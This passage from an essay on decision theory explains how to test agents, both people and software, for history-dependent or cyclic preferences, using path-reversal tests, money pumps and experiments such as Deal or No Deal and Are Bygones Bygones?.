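If each person chooses only once, the tester can offer a bonus on X to half of each route's group and a bonus on Y to the other half. Indifferent people will choose the option with the bonus, whichever route they took. If people offered the same bonus still choose differently depending on their route, indifference isn't the reason.

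Philosophers use the same device in thought experiments. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, for instance, adds a "sweetener" to one of two equally good options. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, used a very small price in an experiment with real money. People bet on the color of a card from a bag of 100, of which 33 were red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportions. A correct bet won €10. The chance of winning was 33% for red and 33.5% on average for blue or yellow, so choosing the known odds of red cost about 5 cents. Bleichrodt and colleagues warn that a larger price could have pushed people who preferred red to choose another color.

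### Trying the test on known agents

Before testing an agent with unknown preferences, it makes sense to run the whole procedure on agents built to have known ones.

The charging robot is easy to build with dynamic programming, which starts from the final squares and works backward, giving each square the value of the best thing the robot can do from there. These values don't depend on how the robot reached a square. The method relies on Bellman's principle, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Jaffray (2013) points out in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* that the principle no longer holds for an agent that gives up separability. Dynamic programming therefore can't produce the polite robot from the squares alone.

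One solution is to give the polite robot a record of whether it has crossed the lawn and run dynamic programming on pairs of square and record. The tester then leaves the record out of the state description. Another is *resolute choice*, in which the robot compares complete plans at the start and follows the best one throughout. This is easy on nine squares, but the number of plans grows very quickly with the size of the problem. Jaffray interprets resolute choice as cooperation between a decision maker's successive selves and proposes versions that a computer can still handle.

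The trial runs can expose faults in the test. Suppose the tester gives charging robots a little randomness and looks for route differences that are significant at the 5% level. About 10 tests in 200 should give a false alarm. If 40 do, the two routes probably leave the robots in different states, such as with different battery charges. The tester can then run polite robots whose preferences about the lawn vary in strength, to find how large an effect must be for the test to detect it.

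### Why caring about the past can be reasonable

An agent that strictly prefers X after one route and Y after the other violates separability. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that this needn't be a mistake, even though nobody can change the past.

His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose, because a toss is fairer. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin then argues that his mother should toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to handing Abigail the treat. She refuses, because Benjamin has had his chance.

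The mother has the same treat, children and coin as before, but her preference has changed because of the toss. If she obeyed separability, she would have to toss again every time a child won.

Machina made the same argument about money. Suppose Anna prefers £8 for sure to an 80% chance of £14, but prefers a 20% chance of £14 to a 25% chance of £8. The second pair of gambles is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. Many people choose this way, which economists call the *common ratio effect*, and it violates expected utility theory. If the utility of nothing is 0, her preferences require

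- u(£8) > 0.8 × u(£14)
- 0.2 × u(£14) > 0.25 × u(£8)

Multiplying the second inequality by 4 gives 0.8 × u(£14) > u(£8), which contradicts the first.

Now suppose Anna has to survive a draw before she can choose between £8 and the 80% gamble, and she has a 25% chance of surviving. Planning to gamble gives her a 20% chance of £14 overall, while planning to take the £8 gives her a 25% chance of £8, so she plans to gamble. But once she has survived, she must choose between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £14. Separability requires her to choose as she would if there had been no draw, which means taking the £8.

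Machina thinks she should gamble as planned. He writes that, for someone with her preferences, a risk she has run without coming to harm is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", which is different from being irrelevant. Keeping to her plan also saves her money, because if she expected to change her mind after the draw, she might pay beforehand for a device that forced her to gamble.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that neither choice makes such a person irrational. If she always wants the best of the prospects still open to her, she should take the £8, and her earlier plan gives her no reason to do otherwise. If she also cares about the risks she has already run, she should gamble. The arguments against her work only if we switch between these two accounts of what she wants. If she cares only about outcomes and treats gambles as a means to them, she can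 keep her preferences and still avoid paying for the device. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, note that the debate has mostly been about attitudes to risk, although similar questions arise for people who care about fairness, like the mother with the treat.

A path reversal can therefore be evidence of what an agent cares about without suggesting that anything is wrong with the agent.

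### *Deal or No Deal*

Some striking evidence that luck changes people's later choices comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Post, van den Assem and colleagues, 2008), a study of 151 contestants in the Dutch, German and American versions of the game show. A contestant picks one of 26 briefcases containing money. She knows the amounts but not which briefcase holds which. She then opens some of the others to learn which amounts aren't in hers. After each round, a "banker" offers to buy her briefcase. She can say "Deal" and leave with the money, or "No Deal" and open more briefcases.

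In the Dutch version, contestants with neither very good nor very bad luck accepted 31% of the offers. Unlucky contestants accepted 14% and lucky ones 25%, so both groups seemed more willing to take risks. Frank, an unlucky contestant, eliminated the last remaining large prize, and his average remaining prize fell from €102,006 to €2,508. He kept refusing offers until he had two briefcases left, containing €10 and €10,000. He then turned down a certain €6,000, which was more than the average of the two, and won €10. Susanne, who had been very lucky, turned down €125,000 when her briefcase held either €100,000 or €150,000, and won €150,000.

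Post and colleagues explain this with a "sticky" reference point. According to prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and take more risks to avoid a loss. If the reference point is slow to adjust, someone who expected €100,000 will see €6,000 as a loss.

They illustrate this with an equal chance of €25,000 or €75,000. With a reference point of €50,000, a typical contestant would accept any offer above €44,169. After good luck, her reference point might still be €25,000, and her minimum would rise to €47,745. After bad luck, it might be €75,000, and her minimum would be €52,255. She would therefore accept an offer of €46,000 in the first case and reject it in the other two, even though she faces the same choice in all three.

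The show doesn't provide this comparison. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) object in *Are Bygones Bygones?* that a lucky contestant has different prizes left from an unlucky one and gets a different offer. Nobody faces the same decision without a history, either. The objection matters for someone like Susanne, whose worst possible outcome was €100,000. A moderately cautious person who ignored the past might be more willing to take her gamble than one between €10 and €200,000. Cubitt and colleagues also worry that the producers select unusual contestants, and that the host and audience may treat lucky and unlucky ones differently.

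Post and colleagues tried to account for the different choices by fitting two models to the prizes and offers that contestants faced. A model with a fixed utility for each amount of money predicted 76% of the Dutch decisions, while one with a sticky reference point predicted 85%. They also ran the game in a classroom with real money, using the prizes and offers from old episodes. Making all the amounts ten times larger had almost no effect on when students stopped, but luck within a game had a large effect. In the version with smaller prizes, unlucky students accepted 3% of offers, compared with 21% for students with average luck and 19% for lucky ones.

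These results count against the view that people care only about the amounts in front of them. But students with different luck also faced different choices, so the results support a model of history dependence but don't replace a path-reversal test. A cleaner test would give two students the same two remaining briefcases and the same offer, one after good luck and the other after bad.

### *Are Bygones Bygones?*

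Cubitt and colleagues ran a cleaner test of this kind at the University of Nottingham. Their 377 participants, mostly students, each made at most one decision for real money. It was the same choice that Anna faced, between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £14. Some made the choice straight away. Others first had to survive one of two games with eight gray squares on a screen:

- With one prior risk, they picked one square, and six of the eight were losing squares.
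- With six prior risks, they picked six squares one after another, and only one of the eight was a losing square.

Anyone who hit a losing square got nothing from the task. The chance of surviving was 2/8, or 25%, in the first game and 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3, also 25%, in the second. The longer second game could therefore make people feel luckier without changing the overall odds.

If Machina's argument is right, people with Anna's preferences will gamble more often after surviving, and the increase will be the same in both games. A sticky reference point would also lead to more gambling. Research on mood suggests that survivors would gamble less, especially after six lucky escapes, because people in a good mood tend to be more cautious when they think a risk is serious.

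| Group | Started | Reached the choice | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 48 | 48 | 27 (56%) |
| One prior risk | 162 | 50 | 24 (48%) |
| Six prior risks | 167 | 46 | 24 (52%) |

Of the 144 people who reached the choice, 75 gambled, or 52%. If history made no difference, we would expect about 52% of every group to gamble. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the actual numbers are from the expected ones. For each group and each option, we square the difference between the actual and expected numbers and divide by the expected number, then add up the results. Here the total is 0.67. With three groups, it would have to exceed 5.99 to be significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce 0.67 or more about 72% of the time.

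A questionnaire afterward suggests that these participants did have preferences like Anna's, so Machina's argument applied to them. When the options were £18 for sure or a 75% chance of £30, 54% of participants chose the riskier one. When Cubitt and colleagues divided both chances by five, 88% did. Over half of the participants violated expected utility theory in this direction and never in the other.

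The questionnaire also gives a rough idea of how large an effect to expect. If survivors had treated their choice as one between a 20% chance of £14 and a 25% chance of £8, close to 88% might have gambled, but only 50% did. Although the questions were hypothetical and used different amounts, the gap is so large that few survivors can have been reasoning as Machina recommends.

The participants' explanations are consistent with this. Only 4 of the 144 mentioned the past, such as having been lucky enough to get the choice. The others mostly wrote about certainty or the size and probability of the prize.

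The experiment was expensive for the amount of data it produced, because each person made only one paid decision and 233 people never reached it. A cheaper design would give everyone ten decisions and pay for one at random, but each decision would then have a 90% chance of not counting, which is itself a risk surrounding the choice. Assuming that people ignore this risk is very close to assuming separability, which the experiment was supposed to test.

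The result is limited because clicking on gray squares for a minute gives people much less history to react to than losing a briefcase that might have held half a million euros. Also, if surviving made some people bolder and others more cautious, the two effects could cancel out in the group percentages.

### How many choices a test needs

The absence of a significant difference means little if the test was too small to find one. To compare two groups of equal size, the number of choices needed in each is approximately

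n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of choices that are X after each route. z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. z₂ sets the probability of detecting a real difference and is 0.84 for a probability of 80%. The expression in square brackets measures how much the choices vary by chance, which is greatest when both shares are near one half.

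In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, both shares were near one half, so the bracket is about 0.5 and the formula becomes

n = 2.8² × 0.5 / (p₁ − p₂)² = 3.92 / (p₁ − p₂)²

With 48 choices per group, an experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 29 percentage points or more between two groups (√(3.92 / 48) ≈ 0.29).

Combining the two groups of survivors gives a somewhat more precise estimate. Of the people with no history, 56% gambled, compared with 50% of the survivors. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of surviving runs from about 23 points less likely to gamble to 11 points more likely. The experiment is good evidence against the huge effect that Machina's argument seemed to predict, but it can't rule out an effect of 10 points in either direction.

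Since the difference is squared in the formula, halving it quadruples the number of choices needed. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take 392 choices per group. Because only a quarter of participants remain after the squares, each group would need to start with about 1,570 people.

Software is much easier to test many times. With 10,000 independent runs per route, a tester could detect a difference of about 2 percentage points. With that many runs, even a slight mismatch in battery charge might produce a statistically significant result, so the tester should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. To conclude that the routes make no important difference, the whole confidence interval for the difference should lie within that limit.

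### Later experiments

Later results are mixed. In the card experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues also used a second bag of 200 numbered cards. People bet on a color for odd cards and a color for even ones, learned whether the winning card was odd or even, and then bet again. By then they faced the same problem as with the first bag, since 33 of the 100 possible cards were red and the rest were blue or yellow. Of 157 people, 115 (73%) bet consistently with their choice for the first bag. This count includes 17 who switched between blue and yellow, because they may have thought those colors equally likely. An earlier card experiment by Dominiak and colleagues found the same percentage.

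The other 27% may not have cared about history. People often answer differently when they see the same question twice, which is why Busemeyer and colleagues repeated some questions and used the rate of reversals as a baseline. If people reverse their answers on 20% of exact repeats, only 7 of the 27 percentage points need another explanation. Bleichrodt and colleagues report no such baseline. A different person also filled each bag, so participants might have had different beliefs about the contents. Each participant was paid for one of four decisions, in a sealed envelope, so the objection to paying for one decision at random applies here too.

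The amounts at stake may also affect the result. *When Allais meets Ulysses* (2014) reports an experiment in which prize size had an important effect on how often people violated history-independence. This is a reason not to generalize too far from results with £8 and £14.

Some researchers have found clear effects of luck, though not always in the same direction. In *Consequential Inconsistency in Dynamic Decision Making*, Sztajnkrycer and Hotaling (2024) gave 64 people decisions from 20 trees, in which equivalent choices followed good and bad chance events. People took more risks after bad luck. But in a June 2024 conference abstract with the same title, they reported that people took more risks after good luck. In that version, people reached the second choice only if they had gambled on the first.

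A later paper, *Gambling for redemption*, describes three experiments in which people gambled more after bad luck, even though their prospects were the same. One possible reason is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that bad luck makes good luck more likely, which would be a mistake about probabilities rather than a preference about the past. Another is a shift in the reference point, as in the explanation of Frank's choices. But the model that best fitted most participants was a third one, in which people have a target in mind and gamble to reach it after a setback.

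## How to test with paid trades that return to the start

A costly-cycle test is easy to run but hard to interpret, because an agent with fixed values should refuse at least one of the paid swaps, but agents with quite different preferences may also refuse one.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with an example of a corrupt dean in 1955. A new recruit has a contract as a full professor at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000 because the pay is much higher. She prefers being an associate professor at $5,500 to being an assistant professor, because the post has more prestige and pays only a little less. For the same reason, she prefers being a full professor at $5,000 to being an associate professor. The dean charges her $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, she has her original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean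 can offer her the same trades again.

### Running a lap

1. Choose three items, A, B and C, that the agent can hold one at a time. Check that it wants money by offering it the same item with and without a bonus.
2. Offer it each pair of items several times, and vary which one comes first.
3. For each swap, find the highest price the agent will pay.
4. Give the agent one item and some money, and offer the swaps in order at a price below all three limits. Let it keep what it has for free at every step.
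5. After each offer, write down what it holds and how much money it has left.
6. Offer the swaps in the opposite direction to another agent of the same kind. An agent that says yes to everything will pay both ways, while one with cyclic preferences will pay only one way.

The free option in step 4 matters because the proof that state rewards rule out paid cycles assumed free waiting.

For step 3, the tester can raise the price until the agent refuses. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, describes another method, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised to find the lowest price at which someone would sell, but which also works for buying. The agent names the most it would pay for the swap, and the tester draws a price at random. If that price is no higher than the agent's limit, the agent pays it and gets the swap. Otherwise nothing happens. This gives the agent a reason to be honest,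 because if the recruit's true limit is $30 and she says $40, she may have to pay $35, and if she says $20, she may miss a swap that costs $25.

Suppose the recruit starts with $200 and her limits are as follows:

| She gives up | She gets | Her limit | Price | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full professor | Assistant professor | $50 | $20 | $180 |
| Assistant professor | Associate professor | $30 | $20 | $160 |
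| Associate professor | Full professor | $40 | $20 | $140 |

The dean could have charged her up to $120 for the lap, the sum of her limits of $50, $30 and $40. If each contract had a fixed dollar value to her, he couldn't have charged her anything, because the values would cancel over a lap, as the three cities' values did for the traveler. Her limits would then add up to zero. If she would pay $50 for the first swap, for example, she would want $50 in compensation for the other two together. The limits she gave are therefore inconsistent with fixed values even without any trades, and the lap tests whether she acts on those limits.

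### Laps, warnings, stakes and prices

One completed lap is weak evidence, because an agent with fixed values needs only one mistake to complete it. If the price is low, the agent will trade up from its worst item to its best, and then one bad swap returns it to the start. If it accepts bad swaps 20% of the time, it will complete a single lap in about one attempt out of 5, but five laps in a row in only about one attempt out of 3,000. However, more laps use up more of the agent's money, so a refusal on the tenth lap may only mean that it is running short.

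The tester must also decide whether to tell the agent the sequence of offers in advance. Gustafsson thinks a money pump shows something wrong with an agent only if the agent knows all the offers in advance, since anyone can lose money to someone who knows more. But an agent that knows the offers can plan around them, so it may refuse them even if its preferences are cyclic. It makes sense to run both versions, because an agent that pays only when the sequence comes as a surprise probably has cyclic preferences and the foresight to protect itself.

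The evidence on whether real stakes are better than imaginary ones is complicated. Most of it comes from *preference reversals*, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. In one commonly used pair, the safer bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one of losing $1. The long shot has 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 of losing $1.50. Many people choose the safer bet but ask more money for the long shot.

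Grether and Plott, two economists who hoped to discredit this finding, paid some people a flat $7 and let others play the bets for real money. When people chose the safer bet, their choice conflicted with their own prices 56% of the time with flat pay and 70% of the time with real bets. But Braga points out that real money also made people choose the safer bet less often, so these reversals fell from 29% to 26% of all choices.

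Other results suggest that stakes do matter. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* reports that stable preferences with random errors can't explain people's answers about purely hypothetical gambles, but can explain them when the gambles are played out, even if nobody gets any money. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalyzed existing experiments and found that this kind of model fitted as well as any model could when the payment scheme gave people a reason to reveal their true preferences. A tester who uses imaginary money may therefore find inconsistencies that would shrink to random errors if the gambles were played out or the payments rewarded truthful answers.

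The price has to be low enough for the agent to accept and high enough for it to notice. The economist Harrison calculated that inconsistent answers in one preference-reversal experiment cost people an average of 0.64 cents per decision, which is hardly worth thinking about. Each decision had only a 1 in 18 chance of counting, so the average cost was about 12 cents when one did. Braga thinks the true costs may have been several times higher, because Harrison had to guess what the bets were worth to people. In a costly-cycle test, the tester sets the price and can try several.

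### Trading tickets instead of things

If the agent holds real items during the lap, it may enjoy them. Someone who swaps a red shirt for a yellow one, then a green one, and then the red one again may like a change of clothes. The commenter who imagined paying to change shirts every Saturday and Monday suggested avoiding this problem by trading tickets, each good for a shirt to wear next Monday.

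Suppose a man has a ticket for a red shirt to wear on a particular Monday. For that day, he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. He swaps his ticket for a yellow one, swaps that for a green one, and pays $1 to get a red one back. If he cares only about what he wears and how much money he has, he has lost $1 for nothing. He hasn't worn any of the shirts yet, so a taste for variety can't explain the payment. The day of the week can't explain it either, because all the tickets are for the same Monday.

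The same design would help with the traveler who pays to go from San Francisco to San Jose, Berkeley and back. A tester could sell her vouchers for where she will spend next Saturday and let her pay to exchange them without traveling. If she pays for train rides because she enjoys them, she has no reason to pay for these exchanges. The tester could also offer a voucher for the whole round trip. If the traveler likes going in circles, this voucher will have a consistent place in her ranking.

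Even when the trades use tickets, a person might pay because they enjoy trading. To check, the tester can offer, for $1, to swap a red ticket for an identical one. Someone who enjoys trading might accept, but cyclic preferences about shirts give no reason to.

### Why an agent might pay

An agent that pays for several laps may have cyclic preferences, or it may value something about the trip. The tester can tell these apart by offering the whole lap as a single trade: "Pay $60, hold each contract for a minute, and end up with the one you have now." If the recruit cares only about her final contract and her money, she will refuse, even though she would accept each swap separately. If she likes the trip enough to pay $60 for it, she will accept.

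She may also pay because she is wrong about what offers will come next. Suppose she has fixed values but has heard that another candidate will give her $100 for an assistant professor's contract. She pays $20 for one, the other candidate never appears, and she pays to return to the contract she wanted all along. She would probably not repeat the mistake in a second cycle. The tester can rule out this explanation by announcing all the offers in advance, as long as she believes the announcement.

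Even if cyclic preferences are the right explanation, they needn't depend on history. Like the passenger who enjoys train rides, the recruit can keep going around the cycle by choosing based only on what she has now, so a path-reversal test would find no history dependence.

### Refusing by looking ahead

Suppose the dean charges only for the last swap, and the recruit knows all three offers in advance. She can work backward:

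- At the last offer, she would have an associate's contract and would pay $20 to be a full professor.
- At the second offer, accepting the associate's contract therefore means ending up as a full professor with $20 less. She would rather stay an assistant professor, so she would refuse.
- At the first offer, she can therefore become an assistant professor and stay one. She prefers that to being a full professor, so she accepts.

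She pays nothing. To the tester, she looks just like someone with fixed values who likes the assistant professorship best.

Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this pump, and answers with one that it doesn't defeat. The dean now starts by asking for $20 to end the meeting, with the recruit keeping her full professorship. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate professorship instead, and if she refuses that too, the assistant professorship. Both swaps are free, and the meeting ends as soon as she accepts anything. Again she works backward:

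- At the last offer, she would give up the full professorship to become an assistant professor.
- At the second offer, the choice is therefore between being an associate and an assistant professor, and she would choose associate.
- At the first offer, the choice is therefore between being a full professor with $20 less and being an associate professor. She prefers the former, so she pays.

She has paid $20 for a contract that she could have kept by refusing three times. Gustafsson likes this version because each offer that she should accept ends the meeting, so her reasoning doesn't assume that she would still choose sensibly after an irrational choice.

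A tester can use this version on agents that plan ahead, but should check that they aren't paying just to leave. If an agent would also pay $20 to end a meeting with no swaps to come, it is probably paying because it is bored.

The recruit's payment is reasonable given her preferences, and Gustafsson objects to those preferences. He doesn't think it matters that such deans are rare, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom she meets. Levy makes the related point in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that someone with cyclic preferences can't make any choice that satisfies him, because there is always something he would rather have. Levy sees losing money as a symptom of this defect, which would exist even if nobody exploited it.

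### Refusing by keeping to a plan

The recruit could also decide before the meeting to refuse everything, and then do so. The philosopher Edward McClennen introduced this strategy, called resolute choice. It works even when the dean asks for the $20 first.

It also makes her choices depend on the past. By the last offer, she has a full professor's contract and could become an assistant professor for free. If the dean had opened with this offer and she had made no plan, she would have accepted. Now she refuses, although the contract, the money and the offer are the same. A path-reversal test that compared the two situations would show a difference.

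Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. In one of them, the agent follows its plan even when it would prefer not to. His argument relies on separability. If the recruit agrees with him, she has no reason at the last offer to care what she planned earlier. But a tester wants to know what the agent does, and an agent may keep to its plans whether or not doing so is rational.

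### Refusing by remembering

A debate about agents that can't compare every pair of options has produced another way to avoid a pump. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers neither an apple nor an orange, but isn't indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding 10 cents to one option would make her prefer it. In a *preferential gap*, she still has no preference even with the extra 10 cents. In path-reversal tests too, a bonus large enough to break a tie may be too small to settle a gap.

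An agent with gaps in her preferences can be money-pumped. Suppose she swaps an apple for an orange, then pays 10 cents to swap the orange back for the apple. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but she ends up with the same apple and 10 cents less. The pump is unreliable because she may just as well keep the orange, but her preferences don't rule out the loss.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the claim that advanced artificial agents must either act as if they maximize expected utility or pursue strategies that leave them worse off for no reason. He suggests that an agent with gaps in its preferences can follow a simple rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

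Petersen develops this idea in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under his rule, the agent chooses a currently acceptable plan that was not worse at an earlier point than another currently acceptable plan. For agents that discover new options as they go, he sums up a broader version as "never pick something if you knew that you could've had something better before". He proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss if its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

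The rule protects the fruit trader as follows:

1. She has an apple and accepts an orange for it. She remembers that she turned down an apple.
2. Someone offers her the apple back for 10 cents. An apple with 10 cents less is worse than the apple she turned down, so the rule forbids it.
3. She keeps the orange and has paid nothing.

Someone with the same tastes and money who started with the orange hasn't turned down an apple, so the rule lets her pay 10 cents for one. If people like her accept half the time, 50% of them will buy the apple in a path-reversal test, compared with none of those who gave one up. Both groups hold an orange, face the same offer and believe the same things about the fruit. The rule avoids the pump by making the choice depend on history.

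Petersen says that his rule never requires an agent to go against its preferences, because it only chooses between options that those preferences leave open. On this view, the trader's policy depends on history but her preferences don't. But from her behavior alone, we can't easily tell whether she is following such a policy or formed a new preference when she gave up the apple.

Thornley's rule would also protect the recruit, though in her case it does override a preference. In the dean's original sequence, she turns down the full professorship by becoming an assistant professor. She would then like to be an associate professor, but the rule makes her refuse because she likes that post less than the one she turned down. If the dean asks for $20 first, she can refuse that too. The rule then stops her from becoming an associate professor, which she likes less than being a full professor with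 $20 less, and from becoming an assistant professor, which she likes less than being an associate, so she keeps her contract without paying.

### Gustafsson's reply

Gustafsson regards an apple that the trader has already given up as a sunk cost. He thinks her mistake came earlier, when she swapped it, because the swap could lead to something worse than the apple and couldn't lead to anything better. If she is cautious, she will refuse swaps of this kind. He then constructs a sequence that exploits a cautious agent. She starts with the apple, and the sequence ends as soon as she accepts an offer:

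| Offer | If she accepts, she ends up with |
|---|---|
| 1. Pay 10 cents to stop | Apple, 10 cents less |
| 2. Pay 20 cents to stop | Apple, 20 cents less |
| 3. Swap the apple for an orange | Orange |
| 4. Swap the apple for an orange and pay 10 cents | Orange, 10 cents less |

If she refuses everything, she keeps the apple and all her money. Working backward, she sees that she could either accept or refuse offer 4. At offer 3, she should therefore take the free orange, because refusing it might lead her to pay for one and can't lead to anything she prefers. At offer 2, she is choosing between the apple with 20 cents less and the orange, so she could again accept or refuse. At offer 1, she pays the 10 cents, because refusing might cost her 20 cents and neither of the possible results is better than the apple with 10 cents less.

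This doesn't work on someone who follows Thornley's rule. After refusing to pay 10 cents, she can't pay 20, and after refusing a free orange, she can't pay for one. So if she turns down the first offer, she will end up with a free apple or a free orange. Neither is worse than having an apple and 10 cents less, and the free apple is better, so she refuses to pay.

Gustafsson would object that, by separability, the offers she refused should not affect her choice. His argument that incomplete preferences are irrational depends on this principle. A tester who infers from a refusal that an agent's preferences are complete also relies on it. Testers can use a path-reversal test to investigate whether a particular agent obeys separability.

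A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* points out that once Petersen's agent has chosen a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, and thinks this behavior is what matters in practice. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone either way. This is a reason to test in many short sessions instead of one long one. After an agent has made many choices, its rule may settle most of the remaining ones, making its preferences look more complete than they are.

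### Cycles too weak to carry a price

All of these pumps rely on the assumption that an agent with a strict preference will pay something to act on it. Gustafsson makes this an explicit requirement, arguing that if you prefer one thing to another, you must prefer it by some margin, so there should be some amount, perhaps a tiny one, that you would pay for it.

*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* disputes this. If an agent won't pay $1 to swap B for A, we could ask it to pay $1 with only a small probability, such as one in a billion. But its preference may be too weak even for that, and we can't keep lowering the probability forever, because at some point nobody could flip enough coins to produce it. Such an agent would choose A over B, B over C and C over A every time, and would go around the cycle for free any number of times, but would never pay.

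The post concedes that such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that values all three items equally, and concludes that you can violate the axioms "but only when it doesn't matter". A tester could still reveal the cycle by offering free laps in both directions, because the agent would accept every swap one way and refuse every swap the other way. An agent that valued the items equally and accepted any free swap would go round both ways. But the tester couldn't distinguish a very weak cyclic preference from a fixed habit of breaking ties in a circle.

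### Experiments that pumped people

Economists have used preference reversals to run money pumps on people. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. The experimenter sells her the long shot for $5, swaps it for the safer bet, and buys the safer bet back for $3. She ends up with no bets, as she started, but has $2 less.

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien did this in 1985. In each of two identical runs, people chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all twelve. One group then went through one round of these trades for every pair in which their choice and prices conflicted, and could lose real money from a $7 stake. Nobody warned them about the pump, but they knew that the experimenter could make any trade that fitted their answers. Another group did the same tasks without the pump. Braga reports the results:

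| Group | Reversals per person, run 1 | Run 2 | Average price gap, run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Braga concludes that people become less inconsistent after someone exploits them. The experiment seems to me weaker evidence for the pump's effect than the pumped group's drop from 2.42 to 1.60 reversals suggests. That was a fall of 34%, compared with 11% in the other group, but the pumped group started with more reversals, and the two groups were almost level in the second run. The price gap is the difference between the prices of the two bets when a reversal occurred, so it is what a round of trades would cost. It fell by about the same amount in both groups, by $1.50 with the pump and $1.38 without it.

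Chu and Chu (1990) made the pump more obvious. They showed 83 people one pair of bets at a time and asked which bet they preferred and what a fair price for each would be. Anyone whose answers conflicted went through a round of losing trades and then answered again about the same pair, repeating this until the answers agreed, before moving to the next pair. On the first pair, 29 of the 83 people gave conflicting answers, and they needed an average of 1.7 rounds to stop.

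| Pair | Reversals among people already pumped | Reversals among people not yet pumped |
|---|---|---|
| First | None yet pumped | 29 of 83 (35%) |
| Second | 5 of 29 (17%) | 11 of 54 (20%) |
| Third | 1 of 40 (3%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |

People stopped paying quickly, but they may have learned less than this suggests. Someone who learns nothing, and whose answers conflict at random 41% of the time, would also need an average of 1.7 rounds before they agree (1 / (1 − 0.41) ≈ 1.7). On the second pair, those who had lost money did hardly better than those who hadn't. The difference on the third pair looks larger, but chance alone would produce one at least that large about 11% of the time. The fall in the overall rate from 35% to 19% to 8% is better evidence of learning, although some of it may come from differences between the pairs, or from people thinking harder because they knew they might have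 to trade. To separate these explanations, a tester would need a group that answers the same questions just as often without losing money.

Both experiments also differ from the procedure for running a lap because people had to go through with the trades and couldn't keep what they had for free. The experiments show that people give answers someone could exploit, but not that they would accept each losing trade when it came. In Chu and Chu's version, nobody ever played the bets, so the easiest way for people to stop losing money was to give matching answers, whatever they thought of the bets.

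Most of these reversals probably weren't cycles. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, tested this by setting an amount of cash for each pair of bets and asking people to choose between the cash and each bet. In about half of the cases where people had chosen the safer bet but priced the long shot higher, the cash fell between their two prices, as $4 would for someone who had priced the bets at $3 and $5. The choices formed a cycle in only 10% of these 620 cases. In 65.5%, people took the cash over either bet even though they had priced the long shot above that amount, so they had overpriced the long shot relative to their choices. Tversky and colleagues think that people pay more attention to the size of the prize when they have to answer in dollars.

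A tester can avoid this problem by making every step of the lap a choice between keeping one item and paying for another. If the agent chooses between items at some steps and states a price at others, it may lose money because it answers the two kinds of question differently, even though its choices alone would never form a cycle.

What people learn from a money pump seems to carry over to other choices. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes an experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren in which people who had lost money this way became more consistent about imaginary gambles on things like seeing a grizzly bear, mainly by lowering their prices for long shots. Cherry and Shogren later found that explaining money pumps with made-up examples had similar effects, even though no one lost real money.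 Someone who has taken part in one of these experiments, or read about one, may therefore be a poor subject for the next.

Loomes and colleagues note that people rarely meet an open money pump outside the laboratory except in a confidence trick, and that they probably protect themselves with habits such as ignoring strangers who come to the door with offers. In their own experiment, people traded in repeated markets without a money pump. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not decline.

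## Ruling out memory and unfinished computation

If an agent reaches the same state by two routes and then chooses differently, something must have preserved information about the route until the choice. This is usually the agent's memory, which most state descriptions leave out. Memory may hold a goal, such as a promise the agent still has to keep, but it may also hold things that have little to do with what the agent wants.

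### What a memory can carry

A recurrent network stores the past as a list of numbers, its *recurrent state*, which it updates at every step. If oₜ is what the network observes at step t and hₜ is its recurrent state, then

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

and the network picks its action using hₜ. Since hₜ₋₁ depends in turn on hₜ₋₂, and so on, any earlier observation can affect the choice. Two routes that end with the same observation will usually leave different numbers behind. A language model carries the past in its *context*, the text it reads before it writes each reply. The context may include the user's messages, the results of the model's actions and the model's own earlier reasoning.

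When the warehouse robot reaches room B, its memory might hold

- a goal, such as bringing a customer's box back through the hall,
- a fact, such as which shelf is free,
- a plan, such as going to the far shelf, which it made earlier and hasn't reconsidered, or
- a half-finished calculation, such as a comparison of six shelves that has only got as far as the third.

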